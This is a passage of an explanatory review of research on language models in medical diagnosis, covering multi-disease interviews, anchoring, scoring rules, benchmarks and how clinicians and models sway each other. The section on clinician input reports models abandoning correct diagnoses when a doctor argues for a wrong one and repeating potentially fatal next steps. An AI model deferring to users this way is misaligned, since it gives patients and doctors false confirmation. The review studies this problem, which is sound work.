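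### More questions, more wrong diagnoses

In the respiratory test, GPT-5.6 almost never stopped early and still missed diseases. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after finding one disease, therefore does not explain its behaviour well.

In ordinary interviews, the model stopped early, after a median of seven questions. Kesmen and colleagues therefore made it continue for up to 20 questions, and tested 50 patients for each number of diseases. After every answer, they separately asked the same model which diagnoses the conversation so far supported. At the end, it named on average 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two diseases, 1.4 for those with three and 1.9 for those with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, so the Jaccard score did not improve. Four open models showed the same pattern.

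A longer interview alone is therefore not enough. Ten more questions about her cough would not have revealed the swollen calf of the feverish woman in the emergency department.

### The disease that opens the consultation

The first symptoms a patient mentions strongly affect which disease the model finds. In the main test, the opening complaint always came from the more severe disease, so a model might have found that disease more often because of its severity rather than because its symptoms came first. To rule this out, Kesmen and colleagues used 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, starting once with three findings from the first disease and once with three from the second.

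Call the disease that opens the interview A and the other one B. GPT-5.6 found A in 65% of interviews and B in 32%. Its final answers divided as follows:

| Diseases found | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 17% | 24% |
| A only | 47% | 33% |
| B only | 15% | 17% |
| Neither | 21% | 26% |

Each disease took both roles, so the difference between A and B comes from the opening. The effect was weaker in Gemma, a smaller open model, which found A in 58% of interviews and B in 41%.

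Kesmen and colleagues call this anchoring, which would mean that GPT-5.6 ignored later evidence for B, but it may often have had none. Even an unbiased interviewer would lean toward A at first after hearing three of its symptoms. The interviewer should then use the remaining questions to look for anything A does not explain.

Models often fail to name several diseases at once. In 216 interviews by four open models, researchers compared the opening disease with another of equal severity. The opening disease was 8 percentage points more likely to appear among the supported diagnoses at the start and 16 points more likely by the time the model stopped. In 46% of interviews, the other disease never appeared before the model stopped. The researchers got these diagnoses by showing a fresh copy of the model only the conversation so far, so the growing gap suggests that the interview questions kept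 following the opening disease.

### Belief that must sum to one

Kesmen and colleagues offer a formal account of why a model might lose the second disease. Suppose it divides its belief among the diseases as if only one could be true. Write *s*(*d*) for the share that disease *d* receives. The shares must satisfy

Σ *s*(*d*) = 1,

where the sum runs over all diseases on the list. If the model names every disease with a share of at least *θ*, it can name no more than 1 ÷ *θ* of them.

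Suppose influenza has a share of 0.95 after the feverish woman's positive swab, which leaves 0.05 for everything else. The doctor then finds her swollen calf, and embolism rises to 0.60, so influenza can have at most 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the model switches from influenza to embolism, although the swollen calf is not evidence against influenza. In general, if disease A has a share of at least 1 − *ε* and new evidence gives disease B a share of *s*′, A must lose at least *s*′ − *ε*, which here is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

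If the model instead judges each disease separately, P(influenza) can stay at 0.95 while P(embolism) rises to 0.60. It then names both.

Belief that sums to one also removes the reason to keep looking. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit. If the leading disease has a share of at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is at most ½, then the expected information from any further question is at most

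*h*(*ε*) + *ε* log₂(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of diseases on the list and *h*(*ε*) = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*). With 49 diseases and 99% belief in influenza, the limit is about 0.14 bits. To a model that reasons this way, asking about the woman's legs seems almost pointless, because it believes that it already has the one answer.

This account describes an idealised doctor, and Kesmen and colleagues do not present it as a model of how GPT-5.6 computes. A language model's next-token probabilities sum to one, but its diagnoses need not be exclusive, because it can write "influenza" and then "pulmonary embolism". The number of diseases it names also depends on the threshold. Ma and colleagues' model divides its probability among all codes but can still assert many of them, because its end marker can also have a low probability.

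### Does GPT-5.6 treat diseases as rivals?

The most direct test compares how often GPT-5.6 finds a disease when patients have it alone and when they also have another. If GPT-5.6 judged each disease separately, the second should make little difference. In the respiratory patients, using the answers to the decision tree's questions, GPT-5.6 found the disease in 81% of patients who had it alone and 70% of those who also had another. The classifier, which judges each disease separately, fell only from 93% to 90%, and chance would not easily explain the difference between the two falls. With the full record, GPT-5.6 fell from 86% to 77% and the classifier from 96% to 93%, but that difference could be due to chance. A second disease does seem to make GPT-5.6 more likely to miss the first, but the evidence is modest.

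GPT-5.6 also often named a second disease but chose the wrong one, so its errors don't look like those of a model that can diagnose only one disease at a time. In the respiratory interviews with two-disease patients, it named exactly two diseases 60% of the time, but fewer than a third of these pairs were correct. With the full record, it named three or more in 38% of cases.

In another experiment, Kesmen and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 finds a patient's second disease more often when an early symptom points to it. Each of the 97 patients had two diseases of similar severity, A and B, and each interview opened with a finding from A. Two more symptoms followed, which were symptoms of A alone in one version of the interview and of both diseases in the other. With the shared symptoms, GPT-5.6 found B in 51% of interviews, up from 37%. It found both diseases in 32% of interviews, up from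 27%, but that rise could be chance.

The team concedes that this result cannot show whether the model treats the diseases as rivals. B should do better with shared symptoms than with symptoms specific to A in either case. If the model treats the diseases as rivals, symptoms specific to A count against B, while shared symptoms leave the odds between them unchanged. If it judges the diseases separately, shared symptoms are evidence for B.

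Opening with two symptoms of B alone comes closer to separating the explanations. GPT-5.6 then found A in a smaller share of interviews, down 12 percentage points, as one would expect if B took support from A. But the symptoms of B replaced two symptoms of A, so GPT-5.6 may have found A less often simply because the opening contained less evidence for it. A better experiment would keep all three findings of A and add those of B. If GPT-5.6 still found A less often, competition from B would be a much more convincing explanation.

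## How accurate are the models, and what do accuracy scores hide?

Language models now often diagnose written cases more accurately than doctors given the same cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. Two experienced internists and o1 each read the record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

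| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was clearest at triage, when the record contained the least information. By the time of admission, the differences could be due to chance. In another experiment with five cases about treatment decisions, the o1-preview version had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. But it was not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

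Doctors in an emergency department also see the patient, and they often must decide who needs immediate treatment before they know the diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release too optimistic because the model gave second opinions rather than managing patients in real time.

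MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through each case step by step, produced one of the strongest results of late 2026. It diagnosed 83% of complex cases, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost. However, the study was a simulation, and general physicians would refer many such patients to a specialist. The comparison does not show how the system would perform against specialists or with everyday complaints.

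### What an 80% failure rate means

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from the differential through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reported in its press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time and failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper states slightly more cautiously that the failure rate for differentials "often" exceeded 80%.

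The questions in this study listed several options and asked for all that applied. A model failed a question unless it chose every right option and no wrong one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will answer the whole question correctly only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%.

The study's other figures suggest that many of the failed differentials were largely right. In its regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. A model that scored 92% on final diagnoses would score about 71% on differentials. With at most 20% of its differentials fully correct, the others must have averaged about 64% of the marks ((71 − 20) ÷ 80).

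Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate cannot show this, because a model fails a question whether it omits a dangerous disease or adds one unnecessary one. The study also did not compare the models with physicians, and the team left the models' optional reasoning settings off. The final diagnosis was an easier task because the models had seen the test results by then.

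The team also proposed a new overall score, PrIME-LLM, to reveal differences that average accuracy hides. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas, *a*₁ to *a*₅, on the axes of a radar chart and measures the enclosed area as a share of the maximum:

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) ÷ 5.

The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, a wider range than their average accuracies, which ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread arises because the score multiplies accuracies together. A model with the same accuracy *a* in every area would score *a*², so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 would become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically.

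### One answer, several scores

The same answers can look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the scoring rule. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere in its list in 78%. When they also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure rose to 98%.

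Giving credit whenever the right disease appears in the list is a fair way to score a differential, but it works poorly for concurrent diagnoses. If a patient has type 1 diabetes and a model states that he has both type 1 and type 2, the answer is marked correct. Under exact-set scoring it would be marked wrong, but so would an answer of type 1 diabetes and asthma, which he could have together, so neither rule detects that the first answer contradicts itself.

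*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test for models that also read images, grades the whole list of diagnoses from 0 to 3 and labels each one as exact, acceptable or unmatched. This shows which diagnoses are wrong, but the grader compares each one with the reference answers, not with the other diagnoses on the list.

Some studies score diagnoses by matching their codes, but a broad code can cover different diseases. Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, asked three GPT-4-generation models to list five diagnoses for each of 104 difficult cases. The right ICD-10 category appeared in about 28 to 32% of the lists, and the right chapter, a much broader group, in 65 to 71%. At chapter level, an underactive thyroid would count as a match for diabetes.

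Even a category can be too broad. Suppose a man of 78 has ATTR amyloidosis, in which deposits of a protein made mainly by the liver stiffen the heart. A model lists AL amyloidosis, heart damage from high blood pressure, and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an inherited thickening of the heart muscle). In AL amyloidosis the deposits come from abnormal cells in the bone marrow, and the usual treatment attacks those cells, which would not help this man. Three scoring rules give the list three different results:

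| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The list contains the right ICD-10 category (E85 covers both types) | Correct |
| 10 points for an exact match, 5 for a relevant alternative, 0 for a miss | 5 out of 10 |
| AL and ATTR count as different diseases | Wrong |

The points system comes from *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), where GPT-5.1 assigned the points. The example assumes that GPT-5.1 would accept AL as a relevant alternative. A model that averages 50% under this system might have got half its cases exactly right and missed the rest, or it might have named the wrong subtype every time.

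The strict rule comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which explicitly instructs the grader not to count AL and ATTR amyloidosis as a match. But it also instructs the grader to ignore differences in severity and in whether a disease is acute or chronic. Such a grader would accept chronic cholecystitis for the acute form, and probably stage 3 kidney disease for stage 5, both mistakes that models have made.

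### When models have to gather the evidence

In most of these tests, the models received the evidence without having to ask for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, written for the study, in which the models had to request the evidence. Each case had three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a last round with genetic and molecular results. In each round, the model requested one item at a time until it chose to give a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan. GPT-5 Mini graded the answers.

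The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. The models averaged 67% on the diagnosis, 59% on treatment and 44% on the differential. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but 26% in the last, often leaving out the molecular results needed to choose a treatment.

Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (correlation 0.69). A stronger model may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so this does not prove that more requests would have helped the other models. In the CLIMB interviews, extra questions mostly led GPT-5.6 to add wrong diagnoses.

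Unlike Rao and colleagues, Braitsch and colleagues were lenient about long lists. If the reference differential had five diseases, they counted only the model's five best entries and deducted points only if the list had more than ten. A model could add five wrong diseases to five right ones and still get full marks. The low average on differentials therefore mostly reflects alternatives that models left out or described imprecisely.

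Between the first round and the last, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 49% to 42%, and the share of completely wrong ones fell from 17% to 12%. Partly correct answers became more common because the last round required an exact subtype. In one case of relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, 26 of the 29 models that began with a correct diagnosis lost full credit by the end. They typically recognised the leukaemia but did not give its full subtype and risk group, which help to determine treatment.

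Braitsch and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to satisfaction of search, anchoring and premature closure, but there is little direct evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,008 records of the models' reasoning and flagged such biases or other reasoning errors in only 9%. It rated the reasoning in 91% as high-quality, even though the models' average accuracy was 56%. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right, especially if the model never requested the decisive test.

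Newer models also have trouble gathering and using evidence from real records. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, gave four models up to 30 steps to investigate each of 200 hospital cases. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 57.5% correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50% each, and Gemini 3 Flash 41.5%. The team examined 117 wrong diagnoses, the same number that Gemini 3 Flash made. In half of them the model had not obtained the key evidence, in 38% it had enough evidence but did not use it properly, and in 12% the evidence conflicted.

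Dai and colleagues also built a tool that learns from past cases which evidence changes a diagnosis, and uses this to prompt the model. When the tool prompted Gemini 3 Flash only to gather missing evidence, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.5%. Prompting it only to reconsider evidence it already had raised accuracy to 47.5%, and using both kinds of prompt raised it to 53%. A general instruction to reflect was less reliable, since it helped Gemini 3 Flash but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 50% to 43%.

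Studies disagree about how much the choice of tests matters. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model classified the failures of AI agents by cause, attributing 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and only 90 to inadequate investigations. These categories overlap in practice, because a model that never considers a disease has no reason to order the test for it.

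### Similar averages, different dangers

An average score can hide a weakness in one kind of task. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on a prenatal diagnosis exam. Overall, the models matched or beat a mid-career doctor, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

An average also gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore also compared models by their dangerous errors in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026). They gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, running each case three times per model. Two emergency physicians, who did not know which model had answered, scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, for a maximum total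 of 15. An answer counted as dangerous if its average score on any of the three was 2 or less, and as a failure if it was 3 or less.

| Model | Average score | Dangerous answers | Failures, misleading first findings | Failures, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.9 | 1.9% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 | 3.1% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.9 | 7.4% | 26% | 29% |
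| Grok 4 | 12.7 | 6.8% | 24% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.5 | 6.8% | 22% | 38% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had nearly the same average score, but GPT-5.1 failed almost four times as often when the first findings were misleading. Its scores also varied the most across repeated answers to the same case.

The two models with the highest average scores also gave the fewest dangerous answers, so the averages were still informative. Their combined rate of dangerous answers was 1.5%, compared with 6.0% for the other four, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The ranking among the other four is much less certain, because each gave only 5 to 12 dangerous answers. The Chinese prompts may also have favoured the DeepSeek models, and newer versions of several models have since appeared.

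Of the 34 combinations of a model and a case that produced a dangerous answer, 31 did so in only one or two of the three runs. In one case, a 76-year-old man had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke, but his blood pressure differed between his arms, a sign of a tear in the aorta. The clot-preventing drugs given for many strokes could therefore have killed him. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each handled the case correctly in two runs and recommended such drugs in the other.

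A test that asks each question only once will often miss errors like this. If a model gives a dangerous answer a third of the time, a single run has a 67% chance of missing it, and three runs still have a 30% chance ((2/3)³).

### Do the scores survive altered cases?

A model may score well on a public test because its training data included the cases. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cut-off. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 80% of the earlier cases and 74% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

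Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance*, instead generated new cases from old ones, mostly in Chinese. Their program, DyReMe, picks a disease that resembles the correct one and uses it to mislead the model, for example by having a patient with sinusitis say he has gum disease. It can also add a distracting medical history or irrelevant symptoms. Then it rewrites the case in the style of a particular kind of patient.

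GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over its top one, three and five diagnoses, fell from 73.8% on the original cases to 67.7% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 72.9% to 65.3%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-5 scored 74.3% under an older method that mainly reframes the questions, so the drop probably comes from the misleading details and the patients' wording.

Some of the drop may have other causes. The altered sets covered at least twice as many diseases as the originals, and the added diseases may be harder to diagnose. A misleading detail can also make a diagnosis other than the one in the answer key reasonable. Experts rated a sample of the altered questions almost as highly as the originals (3.9 and 4.0 out of 5), which makes widespread mistakes in the answer key less likely but does not rule them out. If the drop is real, it is about as large as the gap between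 GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini on the original cases.

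## What happens when a clinician and a model influence each other's diagnosis?

Most accuracy tests give a model only the case. In practice, doctors often tell the model what they suspect and read its answer before settling on a diagnosis. Suppose the feverish woman's doctor types in the findings and adds "probably influenza, maybe pneumonia". If the model then lists influenza and pneumonia first, the doctor may treat its answer as an independent second opinion, although the model may only have repeated the doctor's guess.

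### How a doctor's list changes the model's list

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. Many of the versions differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each version diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
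- It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
- It saw the same list with the correct diagnosis deleted, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

A medical student prepared the lists and next steps, and an experienced clinician checked them. The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

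The full list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average. Better reasoning can't explain all of this increase, because a model that copied the list would score 100%. A list with the correct diagnosis deleted lowered the share by 5 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o lost 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. GPT-5 lost 10 points with reasoning switched off and 2 to 4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

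So a doctor may mislead a model just by leaving out the right diagnosis, even without arguing for a wrong one, though the poor next steps may also have contributed to the fall.

Clinicians had rated some of those next steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. The percentages suggest that there were only 27 such steps, so GPT-5 and Gemini differ by about four steps. When the researchers kept only the steps that a model gave in more than half of its runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32% to 5%. This filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

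A simpler remedy was to add a statement that the doctor was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models the team tested it on, the statement recovered the accuracy lost to the incomplete list and kept the benefit of the full list. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

GPT-4o also received lists of diagnoses that doctors had written in an earlier trial. The share of its answers that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% without the doctor's list to 79% with it.

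### Arguing with the model

In a second test, the researchers asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list. If the model chose wrongly, they sent it a message from a doctor arguing for the correct diagnosis, with five supporting points from the case. If it chose correctly, the message argued for one of three kinds of wrong diagnosis: a plausible one the published experts had found hard to dismiss, one they had judged unlikely because it fitted the case poorly, or one that only an inexperienced doctor would consider.

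| Model | Switched from wrong to correct | Switched from correct to a plausible wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

The ratio in the last column measures how strongly a model's agreement supports the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the model then switches to the doctor's diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the doctor was right are multiplied by this ratio. GPT-4o switches almost every time, so its agreement is almost no evidence. Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning is stronger evidence, but that model also rejects nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. The ratios are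 rough, because the cases that a model first got wrong are probably harder than those it got right.

Plausible wrong diagnoses were the most persuasive for 20 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o switched to them 97% of the time, to poorly fitting ones 89% of the time and to the inexperienced doctor's ideas 79% of the time. Giving reasons for the diagnosis had mixed effects. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 46% of runs when the doctor gave reasons and in 17% when the doctor only stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it less often with reasons (43%) than without (74%). The researchers suggest that Claude may treat a bare statement as an expert's verdict, but they did not test this.

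These models are all about a year old or older, and the doctor's messages were short and polished, so the effects may differ in size with current models and in real conversations.

### When physicians trust a wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested the opposite direction, from AI to physician. They recruited people online who said they were doctors and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. Participants were told that an AI system had classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug was equally effective in both groups.

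| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

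The physicians followed the labels and kept believing them despite the results. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked.

Following a label can also hide the evidence against it. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven went untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a diagnosis of influenza and cancels the CT scan will not see the clots.

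The experiments concerned treatment, not diagnosis. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, so it was reasonable for them to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they ran the task with members of the public and did not present the labels as the work of an AI, so people may trust any official-looking label in this way.

### When the model's diagnosis is wrong

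The most direct evidence about language models comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the participants and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

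Physicians given the original recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered ones. After adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 27). Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large, unless the errors also affected how physicians handled the other cases.

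The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show how many physicians the errors misled. Some may have done worse only because they lacked the correct suggestion that helped the other group. An older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, has the same limitation, and it used a simulated AI system rather than a language model. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%, so experience seems to offer some protection, but far from enough.

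Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often an AI system misled physicians by comparing their answers before and after they saw the system's answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw the answer of a system built on Llama 4 Scout, with the medical texts it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones. In 48 instances the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer.

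The improvement may have come partly from taking a second look at the question, since no group reconsidered its answers without the system. Even so, the results show that a tool can raise average accuracy and still cause errors that the doctor would not have made alone.

### Do doctors diagnose better with a model?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known trial, from late 2023, in which access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' diagnostic scores. Researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through up to six written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

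It is unclear whether the physicians ignored good advice, since 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month or had never used one. The physicians also had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone.

Later trials were more favourable. In a second GPT-4 trial, physicians with the model scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this research. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a planned collaboration in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician. *AI Consilium* reports that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

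In a consultation, unlike in a written case, the doctor has to ask for the evidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The doctor submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation.

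The doctors' lists included the correct diagnosis in an estimated 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it (a difference of 12 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 3 to 23). The first diagnosis on the list was also correct more often with the assistant, by 9 points, but this smaller difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

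This is fairly good evidence that the assistant helped doctors think of more possibilities, but the comparison favoured the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker. The benefit was largest in the hardest cases, while accuracy fell by 8 points in the easiest quarter. That pattern is less reliable than it looks, because Cusacovich and colleagues called a case hard if the unassisted doctors had done badly on it, and those doctors may simply have been unlucky on some cases.

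The assistant was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of these (57%). In the unassisted consultations, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctor made a matching error in 19 (40%). Many of the matching errors in the assisted consultations would therefore probably have occurred anyway, so the 57% rate alone is not evidence of strong automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so the trial neither establishes automation bias nor rules out a large effect.

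### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

An AI's explanation might help a doctor notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

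| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with control | Radiologists who followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12 points | 30% |

Only the 12-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation.

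GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which could explain part of the gain. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the team adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but lost it when they included only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. These high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of those cases, so the cases are a poor test of what happens when it is wrong.

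The result for the list is worrying because a differential is supposed to keep alternatives open. In three of the seven cases where the list's first entry was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down. The researchers suggest that a list of five may seem complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 made different errors in each format, and those in the lists may have been harder to spot. The published rates also do not show how often the control group made the same errors without seeing GPT-4's, a comparison that mattered greatly in the Madrid study.

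Citations can also mislead physicians. When physicians in the dermatology study judged that at least one cited text supported the system's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 instances, compared with 2 of 25 when they found no support. They also accepted correct advice more often when they found support for it (77% against 34%). Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supportive, so the direction of cause is uncertain. The numbers are also small.

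Physicians sometimes resist wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with nearly 800 participants. Wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. But the physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own opinion.

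### Why look-alikes may be the hardest errors to notice

A doctor who checks a model's diagnosis usually asks whether it fits the patient, and a wrong diagnosis of a similar disease fits in most respects. If a model diagnoses the feverish woman with pneumonia and misses her embolism, her fever, cough, low oxygen and pain on breathing in all seem to support it. Only the clear X-ray and the swollen calf count against it, and if nobody has examined her legs, the record contains only the X-ray. By contrast, a doctor can easily see the error in a chart that lists both types of diabetes.

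The doctor may also have made the same mistake already. In the Madrid study, unassisted doctors made the same error as the hidden assistant in 40% of the consultations where it was wrong. Both relied on the same conversation, which the doctor had steered. If the doctor never asked about a swollen leg, the assistant could not take one into account either. Cusacovich and colleagues do not report how many of the shared errors involved similar diseases, but one would expect a doctor and a model to share errors of that kind.

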